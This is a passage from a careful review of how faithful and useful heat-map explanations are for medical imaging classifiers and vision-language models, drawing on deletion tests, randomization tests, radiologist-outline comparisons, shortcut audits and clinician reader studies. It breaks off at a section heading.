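The weak point is what the software puts in place of the deleted patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters by testing seven methods on a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They replaced patches with a value darker than any in the data, a value brighter than any in the data, or the darkest value in the same scan. They also tried leaving the patches out of the transformer's attention calculation. The table gives the deletion areas for three of the methods and for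 patches removed in random order (lower is better).

| Replacement | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| None (patch left out) | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Gradient attention rollout traces the attention weights through all the layers and scales them by the gradient of the diagnosis score. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, which should make it more faithful, but it did worse here.

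With extreme black patches, every method did about as badly as random order, probably because the patches disrupted the prediction wherever they were. A developer who had used only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps worked. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout ranked highest with all four replacements, and the differences between those two were within the margin of error, so the ranking seems to depend less strongly on the replacement than Poolpol and colleagues conclude. The replacement had more effect on whether a map seemed better than chance.

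Grad-CAM's good result also depended on explaining one diagnosis at a time. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three diagnoses, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random order. The experiment is limited because the classifier was right only 57% of the time, on 116 test scans. Poolpol and colleagues correctly reply that a map should reflect what a model does however well the model performs, but the ranking could still be different for a better model.

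Another solution is to delete the highlighted pixels from the training images and train a new model on the rest. If accuracy hardly drops, the pixels weren't needed. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind by Hooker and colleagues, in which several methods did about as well as random rankings. However, this tests the new model, and a hospital wants to know about the one it bought.

The meta-analysis *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent fidelity figures, so its ranking of explanation methods isn't safe to use. It pooled 67 medical imaging studies and measured fidelity as the correlation between attributions and the effect of covering the same regions. The abstract gives scores of 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP, but the article later reports that LIME and SHAP reach only 30–40% fidelity.

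### Retraining the model

Training the same network twice from different random starting weights usually produces two models with similar accuracy. Arun and colleagues did this with X-rays showing collapsed lungs and X-rays showing pneumonia. They compared the two models' maps using a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, and treated 0.5 as the minimum acceptable score. XRAI, a method that builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions, scored 0.64 for collapsed lungs and 0.84 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, scored 0.18 and 0.27.

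Both results are hard to interpret. Two equally accurate networks may use different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. One network might use the edge of the collapsed lung, for example, and the other the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. Arun and colleagues concede that explanations need not be the same across models. A high score doesn't prove faithfulness either, because an edge detector ignores the model and would still score a perfect 1. The next table combines the results for retraining with those for random weights.

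| Method | Random weights, everyday images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Random weights, collapsed lung / pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) | Retrained model, collapsed lung / pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | Mixed | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
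| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass / pass | Pass / pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail / fail | Pass / pass |

XRAI's maps were the most repeatable, but they changed too little when the model's weights were randomized. Some of that repeatability may therefore come from the X-ray rather than the model.

### Comparing the map with radiologists' outlines

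The most intuitive test is to ask radiologists to outline the disease and measure how well the explanation map matches the outline. This measures plausibility, so a map that correctly shows a bad model's reliance on a hospital marker would score zero. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which is a strong clue to a collapsed lung but lies mostly outside the outline.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful comparison of this kind, testing seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how closely a human expert matches the reference. The main measure was the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together.

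Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap was still about a quarter worse than the human benchmark on average. It was 29% worse in a more lenient test, which only required the map's hottest pixel to fall inside the reference outline. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists', but for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) it was 56% better. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times on one X-ray.

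Low resolution probably explains part of this. A Grad-CAM cell is much larger than a small nodule, so even a map that highlights the right cell overlaps very little with the nodule's outline.

Poor localisation is harder to dismiss for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The model recognised them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest pixel was on the device only 36% of the time. Either the model used something else that accompanies devices, or the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the explanation method caused the poor localisation. A deletion test could help to distinguish the two by checking whether the model's score falls when the device is removed from the image.

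A heat map can also score well by marking where a disease usually appears. Arun and colleagues averaged all the radiologists' outlines in their training and validation data into one fixed map and used it for every patient. On a measure from 0 to 1, this map scored 0.465 for pneumonia. Of the eight methods, only XRAI beat the fixed map, scoring 0.519 for pneumonia and 0.224 for collapsed lungs. XRAI agreed best with the radiologists, but it failed the random-weights test on both sets of X-rays. Networks trained on the outlines themselves did better than every heat map, scoring 0.596 for pneumonia and 0.404 for collapsed lungs.

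Developers still present plausibility as evidence. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the rating doesn't cover the maps it produces when it is wrong. Saporta and colleagues' main comparison is also limited to findings that the model had detected correctly. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* is more careful, and warns that a map that highlights an anatomically sensible area doesn't establish that the model relies on clinically meaningful features.

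### Small changes to the image

Hospitals compress images and use scanners with different settings. If such a change moves the area an explanation map highlights without changing the prediction, a radiologist has reason to doubt the map. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on skin photographs, children's chest X-rays and retinal scans. They compressed the images, added speckle noise or reduced the contrast, and compared the maps before and after.

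Only the contrast results are easy to interpret, because the other distortions made the model much less accurate. On the skin images, lower contrast reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from 91% to 90%, while compression reduced it to 77% and speckle noise to 73%. A faithful map should usually change when the prediction changes, so a map that changes under compression or noise may accurately reflect a changed prediction.

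When contrast was reduced, Grad-CAM++ maps changed little on three of the four convolutional networks, with structural similarities of 0.89 to 0.95. On the fourth, the newer ConvNeXt, similarity fell to 0.58, although accuracy didn't change. SmoothGrad scored 0.62 on ResNet-50, and almost exactly the same with compression and speckle noise. This may be because SmoothGrad adds random noise of its own, so its maps differ even between runs on the same image.

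The Genoa researchers also made adversarial changes to the images, calculated to alter the map while keeping the prediction the same. No pixel could change by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little for a person to see. On the skin images and ResNet-50, similarity fell to 0.29 for plain gradients, 0.53 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. AttnLRP was much more stable than LibraGrad, the other method designed for transformers. On pneumonia X-rays with a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 0.92 and LibraGrad scored 0.27.

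Ordinary scanner noise is not designed to do this, so these figures describe a worst case. They matter more to an auditor, because someone could use the technique to make a biased model's maps look medically sensible. Repetto and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Zhang and colleagues did the reverse. They changed a medical model's prediction while keeping the map visually consistent, so a clinician would see no warning in the map.

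However, a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model, since a map that is always blank is perfectly stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable method for convolutional networks under attack, but it had the lowest repeatability in Arun and colleagues' study. Its maps of a trained network in that study located collapsed lungs no better than its maps of a random network.

### Newer models

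Most of the evidence on attribution methods comes from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a general computer vision benchmark, compared 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. Its results suggest that findings from convolutional networks may not carry over. Methods in the Grad-CAM family were less robust on transformers in which every image patch exchanges information with every other. Attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers without using gradients, produced stable maps but located objects poorly.

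The results are worse for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, asked such models whether a finding was present on a chest X-ray. They covered each of 256 patches in turn with grey, recorded how much the answer's margin shifted, and compared these shifts with the model's attention map. For Google's MedGemma the rank correlation was −0.10, so the patches with the most attention were, if anything, slightly less important than the others. Rollout, integrated gradients and a method combining gradients with attention also gave negative correlations, and changing the covering colour did not make the correlation positive. On a second set of X-rays the correlation was close to zero (+0.06).

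LLaVA-RAD, another of the models, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but this was because it barely used the X-rays. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. For such a model, any heat map that highlights part of a lung wrongly suggests that the model relied on that area.

As a check on their protocol, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied it to two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers and report that both passed, but the contrast with MedGemma is weaker than this suggests. The Grad-CAM maps of one classifier, a DenseNet, had 20.9% of their weight inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best MedGemma maps. When the researchers restored pixels in the order given by the DenseNet's map, the area under the curve was 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order, which is a real but small difference. The classifier's maps therefore do not have strong support from this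 experiment, although it is good evidence against the attention maps.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly found that none of 11 existing methods was consistently faithful on its benchmark. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did poorly. The paper's own new method did better, but other researchers need to test it on other data before anyone relies on that result.

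Across these tests, Grad-CAM has the best record for ordinary image classifiers. It passed the random-weights test on photographs and X-rays, did well in the deletion test on breast MRI, and came closest to radiologists' outlines in Saporta and colleagues' comparison. These results support using it as a rough indication of where a classifier's evidence lies, but they don't justify trusting the same kind of map from a vision-language model.

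### When two maps of one image disagree

Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had nearly equal deletion scores in the breast MRI study, but their maps of scans without a lesion looked noticeably different. This can happen because the deletion score is an average over many scans, and because the evidence for "no lesion" may be spread over the whole breast, so that many different maps are about equally good. Two methods can also disagree because they define a pixel's contribution differently, or because one of them is unfaithful. A clinician can't tell from the maps alone why they disagree.

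Agreement between explanation methods isn't reassuring either, because both methods can faithfully show the region that misled the model. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, shows Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for five X-rays that a model correctly flagged as abnormal and five that it flagged wrongly. The two methods generally highlighted similar regions, with occasional differences in extent and strength.

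Disagreement between maps could still help flag errors if it were more common when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and two maps disagree in 30% of those 100 cases but in only 10% of the other 900. The maps then disagree in 120 cases, and the AI is wrong in 30 of them. The chance of an error is therefore 25% when the maps disagree, compared with 10% overall, which would justify a second look. If the maps disagree equally often in both groups, disagreement doesn't help identify errors. A hospital would have to measure both rates on its own cases before advising radiologists how to interpret conflicting maps.

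### Can an imperfect map still be useful?

A heat map may help a clinician even if it is an imperfect account of the model. It may draw attention to a nodule that a tired radiologist would have missed, and the radiologist then judges the nodule rather than the map. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* seems to support this argument. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading took about 25% less time. But because they always saw the maps on the second reading, some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images again.

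The argument also changes the heat map's purpose. If the map is meant to point at disease, software built to locate disease does the same job, and Arun and colleagues recommend using that instead. Heat maps do have one practical advantage, since nobody has to outline the disease on thousands of training images first.

If a map is supposed to help clinicians catch errors, researchers need evidence that it looks noticeably different to clinicians when the AI is wrong. Saporta and colleagues found a hint of this, as Grad-CAM's maps overlapped better with the radiologists' outlines when the model was more confident. But the software can display the confidence as a number, so researchers would also have to show that the map adds something to that number.

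They would also need a study that compares readers with and without maps and reports results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. A third group should get sham maps, such as the fixed average outline or a map from another patient. If the sham maps help as much as the real ones, the benefit comes from having something to look at, not from information about what the model used.

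## Can explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong cues?

Developers and auditors can compare explanations across thousands of images, so even a coarse heat map might help them find a systematic defect. Two studies of chest X-ray models popularized this argument for explanations in medicine. In both, though, the researchers first noticed a problem when they tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals.

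### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

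The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two original sources. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined figure could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 91% of all pneumonia X-rays therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs, ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and scores X-rays from the same source equally. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it ranks the pneumonia X-ray higher about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same source and tie. Ties count half, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and measured 0.861.

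To test whether a network would learn to use a patient's hospital as a cue for pneumonia, researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
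| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the models did on familiar sources and the worse they did on the Indiana data. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern is good evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. This evidence came from changing the training data, without using any explanations.

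The heat maps in the study explained a second network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. The maps showed cues that the pneumonia model could have used, but not whether it used them, so they contributed less than people often assume. The second network was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its maps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the map's 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

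Another network made no errors when classifying Mount Sinai X-rays as coming from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

### COVID-19 models that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain,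 expecting fewer such differences.

Both sets of models had AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from their own dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each set on the other's dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when only X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

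The external test showed that the models failed, but not which cues they had relied on. To find those cues, DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left/right markers, arrows drawn on the X-ray, the edges of the image and the shoulders. When a generative network turned negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa, it changed markers and borders as well as lungs.

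DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to check these suspicions. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and the negative X-ray's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only 4 raised the probability more. The positive X-ray's probability fell but stayed above 98%, so the model also used other evidence. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds of COVID-19 more than 600-fold, although the probability stayed below 1%.

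The explanations also exposed a weakness in the external test. Patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from other patients, and the difference was similar in both datasets, so a model that relied on position would keep part of its advantage at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure the share directly. They also call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support the narrower claim that the maps showed them which parts of the X-ray to edit.

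### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a highlighted marker because they knew that their collections differed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied developers who had no such suspicion. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in one class of the training images. The hand network sorted X-rays by stage of bone development, and they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children before puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background.

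They verified each shortcut by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counting how often the prediction changed to the class $j$ that went with the cue:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The table covers the case where a developer already suspects that the network relies on the tag and looks at maps of images that contain it. It gives the structural similarity between those maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score high when the network does rely on the tag and low when it doesn't.

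| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. For dogs, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly better in the normal network than in the one that relied on it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which might have done better.

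If the developer doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without it, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps of these images were to a normal network's. For hands, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods, which is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. But this difference gives a developer no hint of a tag, because the developer has no normal network to compare with, and maps can also differ between two equally sound networks.

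Concept vectors had the same limitation. They detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and raised fewer false alarms than the maps. But when the researchers tested only medical concepts, the results for the flawed and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Concept vectors also failed to detect the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

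Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, it was 3 with each type of explanation, which indicates hesitation but not rejection. Among those who had been warned, the median was 2 with concept vectors and 3 with either SmoothGrad maps or a list of influential training images.

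How much an explanation can add depends on whether the developer already suspects the shortcut. A developer who suspects it can paste the tag onto a few hundred images and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their own networks. This test is more direct than any heat map. If the developer has no suspicion, the explanation has to reveal the shortcut, and the methods were weakest at this task.

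The experiment may underestimate how often developers would spot visible shortcuts, because real developers can also examine the training images, where the shortcut is present. Even then, they might miss a rare one. If 5% of X-rays contain a marker and a developer looks at 20 maps, there is a 36% chance that none includes it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations expose unknown shortcuts and, according to its title, some may be effective. The disagreement suggests that the result depends partly on how researchers score an explanation. The blurred background is still a problem, because no particular part of the image would look suspicious to a developer.

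### Audits that search for hypotheses

Newer audits try to identify cues that auditors haven't thought of. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), dermatologists compare a picture of a skin lesion with its counterfactual versions and describe the differences in medical terms. If they kept noting that the skin around the lesion had changed too, an auditor would have a new cue to investigate. The dermatologists don't need a list of suspected cues in advance, but the classifier may ignore some of the changes they describe.

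Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, instead test vision-language models for a very long list of concepts. Their method works as follows:

1. A separate model scores how well each of thousands of words fits each image. The list can include the 20,000 most common English words as well as medical terms.
2. For each word $k$, the software fits a linear regression that predicts these scores from the audited model's internal numbers. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, form a concept vector $v_k$.
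3. The software computes how much the log-probability $S$ of the answer "malignant" would change along that vector, and averages the result over all $N$ images: $\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$, where $a_i$ holds the internal numbers for image $i$.
4. It repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images and keeps only the words that pass a strict significance threshold, which for 20,000 words is 0.05/20,000.
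5. The auditor looks at the images that correspond most strongly to each remaining word.

Janizek and colleagues applied this to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model. When they added example cases to the prompt, the model's predictions improved for patients with dark skin and got worse for patients with light skin. The ranking included the words "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin), but the images linked to both words showed blue and purple ink. Dermatologists often use such ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so it is a sign that a doctor was already worried about the lesion.

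At least one of these words was significant for dark skin both with and without example cases, but for light skin only without them. Janizek and colleagues therefore predicted that ink would raise the malignancy score in those three conditions but not for light skin with example cases. They drew four purple dots on computer-generated pictures of skin without lesions, and the results matched the prediction. This was a harder test than showing that ink matters, because they also predicted where the dots would have no effect. However, they describe no control with dots of another colour, and a dark dot on clear skin may look like a lesion. Adding ink to photographs of real lesions would also show how often it changes a diagnosis.

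The ranking also turned up cues that were not part of the original puzzle. OpenFlamingo-4B, a related model, gave lower malignancy scores to pictures with a face or scalp in the background, which could lead it to miss cancers there. Such a cue would be hard to see on a heat map because it is spread over the whole picture. On chest X-rays, the word "wiring" ranked high, and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

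A simpler audit, which looks for words that correlate with the model's answers, can flag cues the model ignores. If most pneumonia patients at the auditor's hospital have a certain marker on their X-rays, the marker will correlate with the answers whether or not the model uses it. Janizek and colleagues simulated this with simple shapes whose link to the label changed between training and audit. Their method identified the direction of the misleading cue's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a correlational method. It failed for cues defined by position, such as left versus right, which heat maps show well. It also requires the model's gradients, so an auditor can't apply it to a commercial model that only returns answers. GPT-4o had shown a similar pattern across skin types, but this audit can't establish that ink was the reason.

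### Testing the suspicion on the image

The swapped markers and the purple dots serve the same purpose. An explanation suggests a cue, and the auditor then adds, removes or moves the cue and measures what happens to the score. A control edit is important because any alteration may disturb the model:

$$\text{effect} = \overline{f(x+\text{cue}) - f(x)} \;-\; \overline{f(x+\text{control}) - f(x)}$$

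The bars denote averages over many images. If a hospital tag raises the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.30 on average and a blank patch of the same size raises it by 0.05, the tag's content accounts for the remaining 0.25.

Because this second step tests a suspected cue by editing it, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a heat map wrongly highlights a marker, editing the marker has little effect, and the auditor loses some time but draws no false conclusion. The word "tattoo" was wrong but still led to the ink. A confirmed shortcut is strong evidence of a defect, but this step can't test a cue that no explanation suggested, so an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

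Some cues are also hard to edit. An auditor can paste a marker onto an X-ray in minutes, but the traces of a particular scanner may extend over the whole image. In the NIH images, they appeared in most regions. It may be impossible to change these traces without also changing the lungs, in which case the auditor has to compare groups of real patients instead.

### What other tests find without explanations

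External testing measures the loss in performance directly, whatever the cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. The models' AUC fell by an average of 0.05 on scans from another manufacturer or made with a different protocol. A hospital could use that figure in deciding whether to buy the software, even without knowing which feature of the scans caused the drop. External testing requires labelled images from other places, and it misses any shortcut that also works on those images.

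A model meant to detect collapsed lungs may instead detect the chest tubes used to treat them, and it may still do well at every hospital. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, and the model detects 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but its sensitivity for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, is 50%. Testing patients with and without tubes separately exposes this without a heat map, but only if someone thinks to do so and records who has a tube. Subgroup tests by age, sex or scanner are routine because hospitals already have those labels. For an unusual cue, an explanation can suggest which subgroup to create.

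*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* combines several such checks. The researchers trained models on one British dataset, then tested them on X-rays from an independent British hospital trust and from Spain. They reported separate results for groups such as smokers. They also changed the definition of a positive case to include other kinds of pneumonia. A supposed COVID-19 detector that does just as well under the new definition may be detecting pneumonia in general.

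Researchers have often found a performance problem before turning to explanations. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues started from a drop in performance at other hospitals, and Janizek and colleagues from a performance gap between skin types. The ranking, however, revealed the face and scalp backgrounds without a known performance gap. A developer with a limited budget should therefore run external and subgroup tests first, then use explanations to look for the cause of a failure or for shortcuts that may work across all hospitals and patient groups.

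Developers most need to know the cause when they try to repair the model, because a repair based on heat maps alone can fail. If the maps highlight markers and borders, the obvious remedy is to crop every X-ray to the lungs. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 models still learned to recognise the source of the X-rays after such cropping. Heat maps of cropped X-rays can highlight only the lungs, so they look medically sensible, and only another external test would show that the model still uses the shortcut.

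## Do heat maps and example cases help clinicians catch a wrong AI answer?

A developer can test a suspected shortcut on hundreds of X-rays, but a clinician has only one patient's prediction and heat map to judge. If the prediction is wrong, the map helps only if the clinician sees something odd in it, treats that as a reason to doubt the prediction, and finds the right diagnosis. In many experiments, researchers have given doctors AI advice with and without explanations, but few of these experiments included enough wrong advice to show whether the explanations helped doctors catch more of it.

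### What a reader study has to compare

Testing whether an explanation helps requires comparing AI advice alone with the same advice plus an explanation. Without the advice-only condition, a benefit of the advice may be attributed to the explanation. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the positive results they list, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans unaided, then with AI predictions, and then with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The predictions accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the 0.8-point increase after adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

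The study also needs many wrong predictions. Suppose clinicians decide correctly on a share $w_0$ of AI-wrong cases without explanations and a share $w_1$ with them. The number of decisions on AI-wrong cases that each condition needs is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{w_0(1-w_0) + w_1(1-w_1)}{(w_1-w_0)^2}$$

where the constant 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 60% to 70%, each condition needs about 350 such decisions. A clinician who reads 16 images with an AI that is right 87.5% of the time meets only two wrong predictions, so the study needs about 175 clinicians per condition. If each clinician reads 20 AI-wrong cases instead, 18 clinicians are enough on paper. In practice the study needs more, because twenty decisions by one cautious radiologist tell researchers less than twenty decisions by different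 people.

When a study adds cases in which the AI is wrong, clinicians who keep seeing errors may stop trusting the tool and reject its advice with or without a heat map. A comparison group that sees the same errors without explanations controls for this loss of trust, although both groups may catch more errors than they would in a hospital.

The order of the conditions matters too. If every clinician sees the explanations last, as in the lung cancer study with 912 CT images, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations. Researchers can avoid this by assigning clinicians to the conditions at random or by varying the order.

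Finally, researchers have to report results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, because average accuracy can rise while clinicians catch fewer AI errors. Most studies do not do this. Of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 34 explicitly measured decision-making, and 23 of those reported a positive effect. Only 6 explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

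Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to counter overreliance rather than ordinary explanations. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it was deliberately made to misclassify. The study with mixed results tested prototype explanations, which raised clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians.

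### A biased model whose heat maps gave it away

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this design. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

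The clinicians first judged two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive heat maps with the predictions and 231 to receive predictions without heat maps. The table shows the change from baseline accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

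| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who had heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who had none, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment did not show that heat maps mitigated the harm, which is a weaker finding than Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that they did not. The interval is consistent with heat maps recovering over half of the 11.3 lost points or making the loss a quarter larger, but not with a full recovery.

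The result is discouraging because the biased model should have been easy to catch. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which researchers trained to predict age and then presented as a pneumonia detector. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and left the lungs mostly unmarked. The maps were faithful but implausible, and that combination should warn a doctor. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

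Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it is meant to communicate. Heat maps are often coarse, so a hospital physician who sees a warm patch over the collarbone may assume that the map missed the lung by a few centimetres rather than conclude that the model used the wrong evidence.

The participants were not radiologists, who might have read the maps differently, and each judged only three patients with biased advice. The study also reports results by model rather than by whether each prediction was right. A standard model also makes errors, and a biased model can be right by luck, as when a patient over 80 really has pneumonia. The biased model's figures therefore only approximate how clinicians do when the AI is wrong.

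### Why correct advice can't settle it

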